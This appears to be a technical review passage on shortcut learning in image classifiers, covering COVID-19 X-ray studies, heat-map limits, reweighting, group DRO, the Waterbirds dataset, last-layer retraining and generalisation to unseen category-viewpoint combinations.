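During the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported accurate detection of the disease from chest X-rays. Many had taken all their positive images from one source and all their negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this set-up in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They took 408 positive images from an online collection, drawn largely from figures in scientific papers,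 and 112,120 negative images from NIH. Their networks did very well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on images from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did badly on the first collection, although the positive and negative Spanish images came from the same region.

The heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted the left and right markers, the edges of the image or the shoulders. DeGrave and colleagues tested the markers' effect by swapping them between a positive and a negative image. The swap raised the negative image's predicted odds of COVID-19 by a factor of about a million and lowered the positive image's odds by a factor of about 280. To check that editing alone was not responsible, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, which nearly always had a smaller effect.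 Moving the shoulders to the top of an image, where they usually appeared in the positive collection, also raised the predicted odds.

The networks may still have learned something about the disease. DeGrave and colleagues trained a second kind of network to alter negative images so that they resembled positive ones. It changed the markers and borders, but it also made the lungs more opaque, which is a real sign of COVID-19.

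### Models trained without labels

Many developers now add only a small classifier to a model that someone else has pretrained without diagnostic labels. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) found in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* that the pretrained model can pass on a misleading cue to the classifier. They used PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, to classify 2,597 NIH images without COVID-19 and 535 images from the online collection, this time with both positive and negative cases. Average accuracy across the two classes was 88.6 per cent. The classifier got every NIH image right, but in the online collection it wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 40 per cent of the patients without it.

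To find the reason, Kauffmann and colleagues extended heat maps to pairs of images, showing which features made the model treat the two as similar. PubMedCLIP matched pairs of COVID-19 images partly by the writing on them. The ordinary CLIP model matched pictures of garbage trucks by a logo in the corner, and its accuracy at telling types of truck apart fell from 85.0 to 80.5 per cent when the researchers put the logo on every picture. Two other models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, matched the pictures by the truck itself. On pictures of fish, however, all the models trained without labels focused on the people holding the fish.

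Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these cues more to the training methods than to the data. CLIP learns to match pictures with their captions, and text in a picture helps it do so. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to recognise different crops of the same photograph, and a person in the middle is enough for that. The explanation is plausible, but CLIP was also trained on different pictures from the other two, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the method from that of the data.

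### What heat maps leave out

A heat map shows which pixels influenced a network's prediction, but a person still has to work out which property of those pixels mattered. If the map highlights the lungs, the network may have detected signs of disease or only the sharpness of a particular scanner's images. Zech and colleagues, who called such maps inexact, divided images into 49 regions and found that, on average, about 36 of them were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95 per cent certainty. A heat map centred on the lungs therefore cannot rule out a hospital cue.

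Kauffmann and colleagues found the same problem in a simple system that detects manufacturing defects by comparing a picture of a product with pictures of defect-free ones. The heat maps highlighted the defects but also parts of the background, for no visible reason. The researchers discovered that the system was responding to very fine detail only after they separated coarse patterns from fine ones. When they switched to a resizing method that smooths such detail away, the share of defects that the system missed rose from 4 to 26 per cent, even though the pictures were of better quality. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported misleading cues in every detector of this general kind that it examined.

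People can also overlook a cue that heat maps do show. Lapuschkin and colleagues had inspected heat maps for all 20 PASCAL categories without noticing that their neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding, usually plain blue, that had been added to make the pictures square. They noticed this only after a program grouped maps with similar patterns. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. Heat maps are useful for finding cues that a network might depend on, but confirming that it does requires an experiment that changes the cue.

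### Removing markers, balancing rates and testing elsewhere

Removing the visible markers eliminates the easiest cue, but others remain. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish emergency department images from ward images with 100 per cent accuracy. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored one set of images with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they inspected the images by hand. Cropping more aggressively may not be enough either. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes a system by Bassi and Attux that isolated the lungs before classifying them, and its results still showed a bias from the source of the images.

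Balancing disease rates makes the hospital useless as a predictor, even if nobody knows which pixels reveal it. In the experiment by Zech and colleagues, it removed the inflated score at the training hospitals and may have improved performance in Indiana. Developers can balance the rates by discarding images, or they can keep all the images and give some more weight. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, weight an example with diagnosis $y$ from hospital $v$ by

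$$u(y,v) = \frac{P(y)\,P(v)}{P(y,v)}$$

In the training set where 0.1 per cent of NIH patients and 9.9 per cent of Mount Sinai patients had pneumonia, only 10 of the 10,000 NIH patients had the disease. Each of those 10 would receive a weight of 0.05 × 0.5 / 0.0005 = 50, while each of the 990 pneumonia patients at Mount Sinai would receive about 0.5, so the result would depend heavily on ten people. Makar and colleagues warn that weighting alone produces such unstable estimates, and they add a penalty that discourages the network from encoding the hospital.

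Neither weighting nor discarding can work if one combination is completely missing, as in the first COVID-19 collection, where every positive image came from one source and every negative image from the other. Balancing also covers only the factors that somebody has recorded. Equal rates at NIH and Mount Sinai would leave the difference between Mount Sinai's wards, where 41.1 per cent of portable X-rays showed pneumonia, and its emergency department, where 32.8 per cent did. (Worst-group training, another remedy, belongs with the Waterbirds experiments.)

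Better data collection avoids some of these problems. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that differences in sharpness and contrast predicted the diagnosis in COVIDx, a widely available COVID-19 collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. The test covered only certain kinds of cue, so the three collections could contain others.

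Testing a network at an outside hospital can expose cues that do not carry over, but it misses those that do. DeGrave and colleagues showed that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals too, so a classifier could rely on either cue at both the original and new hospitals. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a chest tube. A network that relies on the tube may pass tests at every hospital and still miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

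An average score at the outside hospital can also hide failures. Models that are more accurate on familiar data are usually more accurate on new data too, and researchers have taken this as a sign that harmful shortcuts are rare. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that this pattern often results from averaging over very different examples. They trained thousands of models and searched the new data for groups of examples on which the models with the best scores on familiar data did worst. Marzyeh Ghassemi, whose MIT group did the work, told Jarvis (2026), in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, that the best model on average could be the worst for 6 to 75 per cent of the new data. For example, chest X-ray models with better overall performance did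 worse on patients with pleural conditions.

A search for reversals will tend to find some, so the size of these groups partly reflects the method. But the researchers separated out examples that were hard to classify, and some groups had a recognisable medical meaning. The reversal also suggests a shortcut. If a group were only rare in training, we would expect most models to do poorly on it, but there would be no particular reason for the better models to do worse.

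### Unfamiliar scanners and patients

Networks may also make errors at a new hospital because of a coverage gap, if the training data lacked its scanners, patients or stages of disease. DeGrave and colleagues tested whether performance fell because the two collections defined a positive case differently. They relabelled the Spanish images, counting them as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, and performance remained poor. They concluded that spurious correlations were the best remaining explanation. However, the relabelling does not rule out unfamiliar equipment as a cause. The marker swap shows that the networks used the markers, but not how much of the lost performance this explains.

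Separating the causes requires changing the cue and the hospital independently. Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2023) did this for skin cancer in *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues*. They added a coloured square to the border of every training image and varied how often its colour matched the diagnosis, from 52 to 80 per cent. Their test images had squares with the same link between colour and diagnosis, squares with a different link, squares in new colours, or no squares. They tested each version on images from the same collection as the training data and on images from elsewhere, including some taken with ordinary cameras instead of the special instruments dermatologists use.

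If accuracy falls on familiar images when only the link between squares and labels changes, the network has learned a shortcut. If accuracy is lower on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones when neither set has squares, the cause is a coverage gap or a difference in how hard the images are. A network trained at the new hospital can help distinguish these two causes because it shows what accuracy is achievable there.

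Bissoto and colleagues found that networks learned even weak links between the colour of artificial squares in the images and the diagnosis. The networks also learned genuine signs of disease, but used the squares when the test images had them. They sometimes relied less on the squares when the images came from an unfamiliar source. The effects of the shortcut and the unfamiliar source therefore do not simply add up, and a test at a new hospital may make a shortcut look weaker than it is. The researchers found similar patterns with real artefacts such as rulers and gel bubbles, although the real data lacked some of the combinations needed for a full comparison.

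The pneumonia study allows a rough version of this test. With disease rates balanced, the network scored 0.739 at the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana, so there was little sign of a coverage gap once the hospital cue was no longer useful. But the Indiana score could plausibly have been between 0.645 and 0.819, so a sizeable gap is still possible.

On Mount Sinai images, the network trained only at NIH scored 0.695, compared with 0.802 for the one trained only at Mount Sinai. A difference in pneumonia rates between hospitals cannot explain this gap, because the NIH network had seen images from only one hospital. Most Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners used on patients too ill to be moved, and the hospital's labels counted pneumonia even when a radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility. Most likely, a shortcut inflated the score of 0.931, while unfamiliar patients, equipment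 and labelling caused much of the drop when a network trained at one hospital was tested at another.

### Written reports and clinical notes

*SHOVIR* (Ruffini, Salmé and colleagues, 2026) introduced a similar test for models that write whole radiology reports. The benchmark uses chest X-rays in which the positions of the abnormalities are known, and covers up parts of the images. The researchers call it a direct shortcut when a model still reports a disease after the visible evidence for it is hidden. They call it a contextual shortcut when a model stops reporting a disease that remains visible because another one nearby is hidden. They tested eight leading models, which differed widely. The models that wrote the best reports by the usual measures were not always the ones that relied most on the relevant part of the image.

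The direct test gives the clearer evidence. Covering part of an X-ray makes it look unfamiliar, which might itself cause a model to miss the remaining disease. Unfamiliarity less easily explains why a model would report the specific disease that the researchers had hidden.

Language models that read clinical notes can also respond to an irrelevant cue. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) changed a single word giving the patient's gender and asked a model about 16 diseases for which they considered gender irrelevant. The model's answer changed in 9.7 to 53.5 per cent of cases, depending on the disease, and the highest rate was for hypertension. Their method adjusts the answer according to how the model's preference develops from layer to layer, which reduced the rate for hypertension to 38.0 per cent. The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024,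 so the rates may not apply to the largest current models.

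## The Waterbirds dataset and remedies for shortcuts

Remedies for shortcuts are hard to compare on X-rays, because nobody knows every cue an X-ray contains. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds, a dataset with one known misleading cue. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the cue is the background.

### How a high average hides a failure

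Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of one collection of photographs and pasted them onto scenes from another. Seabirds, such as gulls and puffins, and waterfowl, such as mallards, count as waterbirds, and every other species counts as a landbird. The water scenes show oceans or lakes, and the land scenes show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, about 95 per cent of each type of bird appear on the matching background.

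| Bird | Background | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | Land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Landbird | Water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbird | Land | 56 | 1.2% |
| Waterbird | Water | 1,057 | 22.0% |

If group $g$ has $n_g$ of the $n$ images and the model's accuracy on it is $a_g$, then

$$\text{average accuracy} = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\,a_g$$

A classifier that used only the background would be right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 images. Its average accuracy would be 95.0 per cent, but its worst-group accuracy would be zero. Waterbirds on land are so few that a classifier could miss 40 per cent of them and still average 99.5 per cent if it were perfect on the other three groups.

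In the test set, half the birds of each type are on land and half on water, so that even the rare combinations have enough images to measure accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues calculate average accuracy by weighting the accuracy for each of the four groups by that group's share of the training set. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and then trained in the ordinary way on Waterbirds had an average accuracy of 97.3 per cent and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0 per cent.

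### Why training settles on the background

*Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) reduces the problem to two inputs. For Waterbirds, let $Z$ stand for the bird and $S$ for the background, each equal to +1 for water and −1 for land. The classifier computes $w_Z Z + w_S S$ and predicts "waterbird" if the sum is positive. Let $\rho$ be the share of training images in which background and label agree minus the share in which they disagree, here 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90.

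Suppose that the bird always gives the right answer and that the classifier starts out using only the bird, so $w_S = 0$. Ordinary training then changes $w_S$ in proportion to

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_S} = \rho\,\sigma(-w_Z), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

This is positive whenever $\rho$ is positive. It is 0.24 when $w_Z = 1$ and 0.04 when $w_Z = 3$, so the incentive to use the background weakens as the classifier becomes more confident. It never disappears, because the loss rewards confidence as well as right answers, and a background that agrees with the bird in 19 out of 20 images adds confidence on average.

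Attraction alone does not cause errors in this model. Li proves that if training also penalises large weights, $w_S$ ends up positive but smaller than $w_Z$. The background then affects the classifier's confidence, but the answer always depends on the bird. Real networks differ from this model in at least two ways that can make attraction lead to failure.

Some cues are easier to extract from an image than others. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call this availability and distinguish it from predictivity, or how reliably a cue indicates the label. They varied the two separately in artificial data. Linear models were relatively unbiased, but networks with even one hidden layer tended to rely too much on the more available cue when another was more predictive. In Waterbirds, the background fills most of the picture, which may make it more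 available than the bird.

Availability matters because training favors large margins, where a margin is an example's distance from the boundary between two answers. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't Blame Dataset Shift!* that ordinary training can produce a shortcut even when the intended feature determines the label perfectly. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, never reaches zero, so training continues to enlarge the margins after every answer is right. Using both the shortcut and the intended feature gives most examples a larger margin than using the intended feature alone.

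*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) gives a formula for calculating the effect. Suppose the bird signal has size $a$, the background signal has size $b$, and the two always agree in training. The linear classifier with the largest margin then gives them weights proportional to $a$ and $b$, so they contribute $a^2$ and $b^2$ to the score. With $a=1$ and $b=2$, an ordinary training image scores 1 + 4 = 5 in favour of the right answer. A waterbird on land scores 1 − 4 = −3, so it is misclassified, although the bird signal alone would have been enough to classify it correctly.

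One counterexample would prevent this if the classifier had only these two inputs, because ignoring the background would then give the largest margin on both kinds of image. But a large network has thousands of other features that it can use to memorise individual images. Fitting more examples generally takes larger weights, and training favours small ones. The network can therefore keep its weights smaller by using the background for the many ordinary images and memorising the few counterexamples. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) call the resulting bias a geometric skew in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*.

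They also describe a statistical skew, which does not depend on memorisation. Early in training, the network gives weight to the background because the background predicts most labels. The counterexamples later reduce this weight, but so slowly that some remains when training stops.

The results on Waterbirds fit this account. The ResNet-50 that got only 60.0 per cent of the worst group right in the test had got every training image right, so it must have memorised at least some of the counterexamples. Kirichenko and colleagues also varied the number of counterexamples in training. Worst-group accuracy was 91.9 per cent when bird and background were unrelated, 73.8 per cent when they matched in the usual 95 per cent of images, and 38.4 per cent when there were no counterexamples.

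Networks can also rely on the bird when the task is to identify the background. When Kirichenko and colleagues reversed the task in this way, making the bird the misleading cue, worst-group accuracy was 77.4 per cent. The bird misled the network about as much as the background had in the original task, so the correlation in the training data probably matters more here than any general tendency to rely on backgrounds.

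### Attraction, adoption and failure

Li's second model allows the intended feature to be unreliable too. Let $\gamma$ be the share of images in which the bird signal is right minus the share in which it is wrong. The signal might be wrong because the bird is hard to make out. Li proves that training then switches completely to the background rule if

$$\rho_{\text{train}} > \gamma$$

Whether the switch does any harm depends on the test data. Compared with going by the bird, the background rule changes the error rate by

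$$\frac{\gamma - \rho_{\text{test}}}{2}$$

It therefore does worse only if $\rho_{\text{test}} < \gamma$, and it does worse than guessing only if $\rho_{\text{test}} < 0$.

In Li's example, the intended feature is right 77.5 per cent of the time ($\gamma = 0.55$) and the shortcut is right 90 per cent of the time in training ($\rho_{\text{train}} = 0.80$), so the classifier learns to use the shortcut. On one test set, the shortcut is right 85 per cent of the time, and the classifier makes fewer errors than it would with the intended feature. On another, the shortcut, and therefore the classifier, is right only 35 per cent of the time. Evidence that a model uses a shortcut is therefore not enough to show that it will fail.

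The model has only two inputs, each with two values, so its thresholds do not carry over exactly to real networks. But it suggests an explanation for a result from Kirichenko and colleagues, who found that a ResNet-50 had a worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 74.9 per cent with ImageNet pretraining and only 6.9 per cent without it. The lower figure is close to the zero expected from a rule that uses only the background. The pretrained network could already recognise birds fairly well, whereas for the network without pretraining the background was probably the more reliable signal.

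### Minimising the loss of the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, and 56 images in 4,795 have little effect on an average. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, instead minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest:

$$\min_f \; \max_g \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} L\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big)$$

Sagawa and colleagues do this by giving each group a weight $q_g$. At each step, they multiply a group's weight by $e^{\eta L_g}$, where $L_g$ is its current loss and $\eta$ sets how fast the weights change. They then rescale the weights to add up to 1 and update the network in proportion to them. A group with a high loss gains influence until its loss falls below that of another group. The method requires a group label for every training image, but not for new images after training.

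With standard training settings, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds only from 60.0 to 76.9 per cent. On CelebA, where gender is the misleading cue for hair colour, it made no difference. A network that fits every training image perfectly has almost no training loss in any group, so group DRO has little left to reduce in the worst one. Sagawa and colleagues therefore prevented a perfect fit, either with a much stronger penalty on large weights or by stopping after one pass through the data.

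| Training on Waterbirds | Ordinary: average | Ordinary: worst group | Group DRO: average | Group DRO: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |

Preventing a perfect fit to the training data made ordinary training far worse for the rare groups. The network could no longer memorise the counterexamples, so training kept average accuracy high at their expense. Under group DRO, the network had to learn a rule that worked for every group, and such a rule is more likely to hold for new images.

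Even with the strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest group was 15.4 percentage points lower on the test set than on the training set, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. To correct this, Sagawa and colleagues added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss. The best value they found, $C = 2$, adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6 to 90.5 per cent, while average accuracy fell from 96.6 to 93.7 per cent.

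Showing the network images from each group equally often works nearly as well as group DRO on Waterbirds. After a wider search for good settings, worst-group accuracy was 63.7 per cent with ordinary training, 88.0 per cent with equal sampling and 91.4 per cent with group DRO. But on a sentence-pair task, equal sampling scored 64.8 per cent, slightly below ordinary training, while group DRO scored 77.7 per cent. Equal sampling fixes the weights in advance, so it can't adjust for groups that are harder to learn than others of the same size. Both methods need at least a few examples of every group, which limits their use for objects in poses that the training data lacks.

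### Retraining only the last layer

Last-layer retraining can test whether a network has learned the intended feature, and it is also a remedy that takes little compute. Kirichenko and colleagues first train the whole network in the ordinary way, without group labels. They then discard the output layer and collect images that the network has not trained on. They keep every image in the smallest group and randomly sample the same number from each of the other groups. They fit a new output layer to this balanced set, with a penalty that drives the weights of unhelpful features to zero. They repeat the fit with ten random samples and average the results.

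On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9 to 92.9 per cent, slightly above group DRO, but average accuracy fell from 98.1 to 94.2 per cent. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9 to 88.3 per cent. Retraining on held-out images worked better than reusing training images, which gave a worst-group accuracy of 90.2 per cent on Waterbirds. Retraining every layer on the small balanced set gave a worst-group accuracy of only 35.6 per cent, presumably because there were too few images to learn from.

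The success of such a small change implies that the network could already recognise birds but gave that information too little weight. Other experiments by Kirichenko and colleagues support this. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, the ordinarily trained network got 93.7 per cent of the worse group right, compared with 94.0 per cent for a network trained with no counterexamples and 95.5 per cent for one trained only on birds against grey. The score for a complete picture was also close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone, so a strong background signal could outweigh a correct bird signal without destroying it.

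Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, asked whether group DRO improves a network's features or only the weights the last layer gives them. They trained networks with group DRO and with ordinary training, then retrained the last layer of each. On Waterbirds, retraining raised the ordinary network's worst-group accuracy from 68.8 to 91.1 per cent, while the group DRO network's changed from 90.6 to 90.0 per cent. They found a similar pattern on the four other datasets where they could compare the two methods. Evidently, group DRO had found a good last layer, but its features were no better than those from ordinary training.

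### When the last layer is not enough

Much of what the network learns about birds comes from ImageNet. Izmailov and colleagues fitted only a last layer on a ResNet-50 that had never trained on Waterbirds and obtained a worst-group accuracy of 88.2 per cent. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network from random weights, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 6.9 per cent to only 53.9 per cent. The same test on CelebA reached 85.0 per cent. CelebA has 162,770 training images, while Waterbirds has fewer than 5,000, which is too few to learn what distinguishes waterbirds from landbirds. The errors that remain after retraining on Waterbirds are therefore better attributed to a shortage of training examples than to a shortcut.

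Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023) identify another cause of failure in *Freeze then Train*. Their theory concerns a two-layer linear network in which both the intended feature and the misleading cue are noisy guides to the training label. If $\eta_{\text{core}}$ and $\eta_{\text{spu}}$ measure the noise in each, ordinary training gives the intended feature a share of the weight equal to

$$\alpha = \frac{\eta_{\text{spu}}^2}{\eta_{\text{core}}^2 + \eta_{\text{spu}}^2}$$

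If the intended feature is twice as noisy as the cue, its share is only one fifth. The new last layer has to amplify this weak signal, which also amplifies the irrelevant signal mixed into the same features. In some experiments, ordinary training made a pretrained network's features worse. The proposed remedy is to learn some features without labels, freeze them, and train the rest as usual. Waterbirds is an easy case by this standard, because the bird always matches the label, while the background doesn't match it 5 per cent of the time.

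Real labels, such as the pneumonia labels from Mount Sinai, are often less reliable than those in Waterbirds. If a hospital marker predicts the recorded diagnosis better than the lungs do, the theory gives reason to expect that the features will depend more on the marker than on the lungs, and that a new last layer will only partly fix the problem.

### Several shortcuts at once

Waterbirds has one misleading cue, but real data usually contain several. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) showed in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on another. Their UrbanCars benchmark pairs each car with two misleading cues, the background and an object that often appears with that kind of car.

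Alavi explains the effect by treating a classifier's score as a sum. Let $s_c$ be the strength of the intended feature and $s_j$ the strength of shortcut $j$. The classifier gets an image right if

$$s_c + \sum_{\text{agreeing}} s_j - \sum_{\text{misleading}} s_j > 0$$

Suppose the bird has strength 2, the background 3 and a watermark 2. An image with a misleading background but a helpful watermark scores 2 − 3 + 2 = 1, so the classifier gets it right. If developers train the network to ignore watermarks, the score falls to 2 − 3 = −1 and the classifier gets it wrong, because the watermark no longer offsets the background. An image on which both cues mislead improves from −3 to −1, but the classifier still gets it wrong.

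In this model, removing a shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy, because the worst group is the one in which every remaining shortcut misleads. Removing one can still lower accuracy in other groups. Developers need to remove only enough shortcuts for the intended feature to outweigh the rest combined.

To test this on photographs, Alavi made a version of Waterbirds in which a faint stock-photo watermark matched the label 90 per cent of the time. Training the network to ignore the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5 to 93.4 per cent, but accuracy fell from 97.3 to 93.5 per cent on images where only the watermark was misleading. When the network was trained to ignore the watermark instead, accuracy fell from 91.9 to 86.2 per cent on images where only the background was misleading. With both shortcuts removed, worst-group accuracy was 98.2 per cent. On average, accuracy changed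 in the same directions in a version of CLIP.

Counterexamples also become scarcer when a dataset contains several shortcuts. In another of Alavi's experiments, a network learned to tell cats from dogs using 8,000 training pictures with four added cues. Each cue agreed with the label 95 per cent of the time. If the cues vary independently, the expected number of pictures in which all four mislead is 8,000 × 0.05⁴, or 0.05. Group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 34.4 per cent and last-layer retraining 43.6 per cent, compared with 70.9 per cent for a network trained on pictures with all four cues randomised. Together, the four ordinary shortcuts had left a gap in the coverage of cue combinations, which reweighting cannot fill.

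### The cost of group labels

Group DRO requires somebody to identify the misleading cue and record it for every training image, while last-layer retraining requires the same information for a smaller set. Rough labels may be enough in some cases. Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender in CelebA with a related attribute, whether the person was wearing lipstick, and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9 per cent with these groups, compared with 86.7 per cent with the correct groups and 37.8 per cent with ordinary training. But lipstick is a close substitute for gender in these photographs, and somebody still had to suspect that gender was a misleading cue.

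Alavi's method, PEEL, replaces group labels with edits that should leave the right answer unchanged, such as a new background. It measures how much each candidate edit moves the network's score, compared with harmless changes such as mirroring the picture. It then checks a sample of the edits that move the score more than the harmless changes do, discards any kind that often damages the object, and retrains the network on edited pictures. It repeats these steps until no remaining edit moves the score more than the harmless changes. In one version, other AI models propose the edits after comparing pictures that are difficult for the network with pictures that it classifies confidently.

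The next table gives worst-group accuracy in Alavi's comparison. "Exact edits" come from the tools used to build the benchmarks, and "generated edits" come from an image-editing model. ShortcutProbe, a 2025 method by Zheng and colleagues, needs no group labels.

| Method | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.1% | 20.0% | 44.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.3% | 80.5% | 87.6% |
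| Last-layer retraining | 92.2% | 86.9% | 89.9% |
| ShortcutProbe | 85.6% | 88.5% | 82.4% |
| PEEL, exact edits | 94.0% | 94.1% | – |
| PEEL, generated edits | 80.0% | 72.0% | 42.8% |

With exact edits, PEEL outperformed the methods that use group labels. It also closed the gaps for both cues in UrbanCars, whereas an older method, Just Train Twice, had closed the gap for the background but widened the one for the accompanying object. PEEL handles the Whac-A-Mole problem well when developers can edit every important cue. Such edits are easy in Waterbirds because its creators made the images by pasting birds onto backgrounds.

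Generated edits, which are closer to what a developer would have in practice, were much less effective. The system usually identified the right cue, but only 14 to 43 per cent of the edits it accepted changed the background. On CelebA, it did slightly worse than ordinary training. ShortcutProbe did well on all three datasets in the table but brought no improvement on two harder image sets that Alavi also tested.

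Bad edits can also do harm. When Alavi randomised only the background in the watermarked version of Waterbirds and let 5 per cent of the edits replace the bird with one of the wrong type, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4 to 63.4 per cent. Such edits make the bird a less reliable predictor of the label, so the network relies more on the watermark. Automatic edits therefore need to be checked reliably, and for medical images this might take as much expert time as labelling the groups.

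### How far Waterbirds represents real cases

Izmailov and colleagues argue that Waterbirds should not be a main measure of how well a training method learns features. A larger network, pretrained on a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 categories, reached a worst-group accuracy of 94.0 per cent with only a new last layer, and 94.3 per cent after full training on Waterbirds. Many bird types in Waterbirds are also categories in that version of ImageNet. A high score may therefore reflect what a network learned in pretraining.

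Waterbirds also gives developers unusually good data for choosing their settings, because its validation set, like its test set, shows each type of bird equally often against land and water. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that developers would normally set aside part of their skewed training data for this, which would leave very few counterexamples and make the choice of settings less reliable.

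Two less artificial datasets gave mixed results. One contains chest X-rays labelled for collapsed lungs, and most of the positive images show a chest drain. Izmailov and colleagues found that retraining the last layer often did little for these networks, possibly because they already weighted the features well. The other contains satellite images of 62 kinds of building and land use, with test images from later years than the training images. Last-layer retraining helped there, even after group DRO, but they attribute the extra gain to using retraining images from the same years as the test images. Their best network still classified only 50.6 per cent of images correctly in the world region where it did worst.

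## Familiar objects from unfamiliar viewpoints

Waterbirds has only 56 training images of waterbirds on land, but group DRO and last-layer retraining could use them. Other training sets have no examples of some combinations. *Can machine-learning models overcome biased datasets?* (Zewe, 2022) gives the example of a training set that shows the Ford Thunderbird only from the front. A model trained on it may misclassify a Thunderbird photographed from the side, even if the set contains millions of car photographs.

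In 2019, Alcorn and colleagues reported in *Strike (with) a Pose* that strange poses of familiar objects easily fool neural networks. In *When and How CNNs Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Category-Viewpoint Combinations* (2020), Madan, Henry and colleagues examined when a network can recognise a familiar object from an angle missing from its training images of that object.

### Withholding combinations on purpose

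Madan and colleagues arranged their images in a grid, with a row for each category and a column for each viewpoint. They set aside one cell in every row and column as a fixed test set. From the remaining cells they built training sets that covered more or fewer category-viewpoint combinations, with every category and every viewpoint appearing equally often. The total number of training images stayed the same, so sets with more combinations had fewer images of each combination. The networks had to name both the category and the viewpoint. They were not pretrained, because pretraining might have included the withheld combinations.

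The Biased-Cars dataset contains 15,000 realistic computer-generated street scenes with five car models. The viewing angle runs from the front of the car to its side in five steps of 18 degrees, which gives 25 combinations of model and angle. The iLab-2M dataset contains photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable, and the researchers used six categories at six angles. Two other datasets varied the position or size of handwritten digits instead of the viewpoint.

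On all four datasets, accuracy on the withheld combinations rose substantially as the number of training combinations grew. Accuracy on new images of the familiar combinations fell somewhat, because the images in each category were more varied. A developer who tested only on familiar combinations would therefore have preferred the less varied training set.

Adding combinations also makes it more likely that some training view is close to a withheld one. To rule this out, Madan and colleagues started with the angles nearest to the withheld ones and then added angles farther and farther away, and accuracy still rose. But variety was not enough when images were scarce. On a dataset with 64 combinations and 1,700 training images, accuracy on the withheld combinations followed the same trend but remained low.

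### Separate networks for category and viewpoint

Network design also made a large difference. The shared design used one set of layers for both tasks and split into two branches only near the output, while the separate design used a different network for each task. The separate design did much better on withheld combinations, on all four datasets and with several kinds of convolutional network, although the shared design did as well or slightly better on familiar ones. Separate networks with an eighth as many neurons still outperformed a widened shared one, so size does not explain the advantage.

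Madan and colleagues looked for an explanation in individual neurons. Let $a_{ij}$ be a neuron's average activity for category $i$ seen from viewpoint $j$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let $\hat a$ be its average activity for the category that activates it most, $i^*$, and $\bar a$ its average for all the others. Its selectivity for category and its invariance to viewpoint are

$$S = \frac{\hat a - \bar a}{\hat a + \bar a}, \qquad I = 1 - \left(\max_j a_{i^*j} - \min_j a_{i^*j}\right)$$

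and its specialisation score is $\sqrt{S \times I}$. Suppose a neuron's activity for the Thunderbird ranges from 0.8 to 1 across the five viewpoints, with an average of 0.9, and averages 0.1 for other cars. Then $S$ = 0.8/1.0 = 0.8 and $I$ = 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so it scores 0.8. A neuron that is active only for the front of the Thunderbird has perfect selectivity, but its invariance is 0, so it scores 0. Such a neuron cannot help the network recognise the car from the side. For neurons more selective for viewpoint than for category, the researchers swapped the roles of the two.

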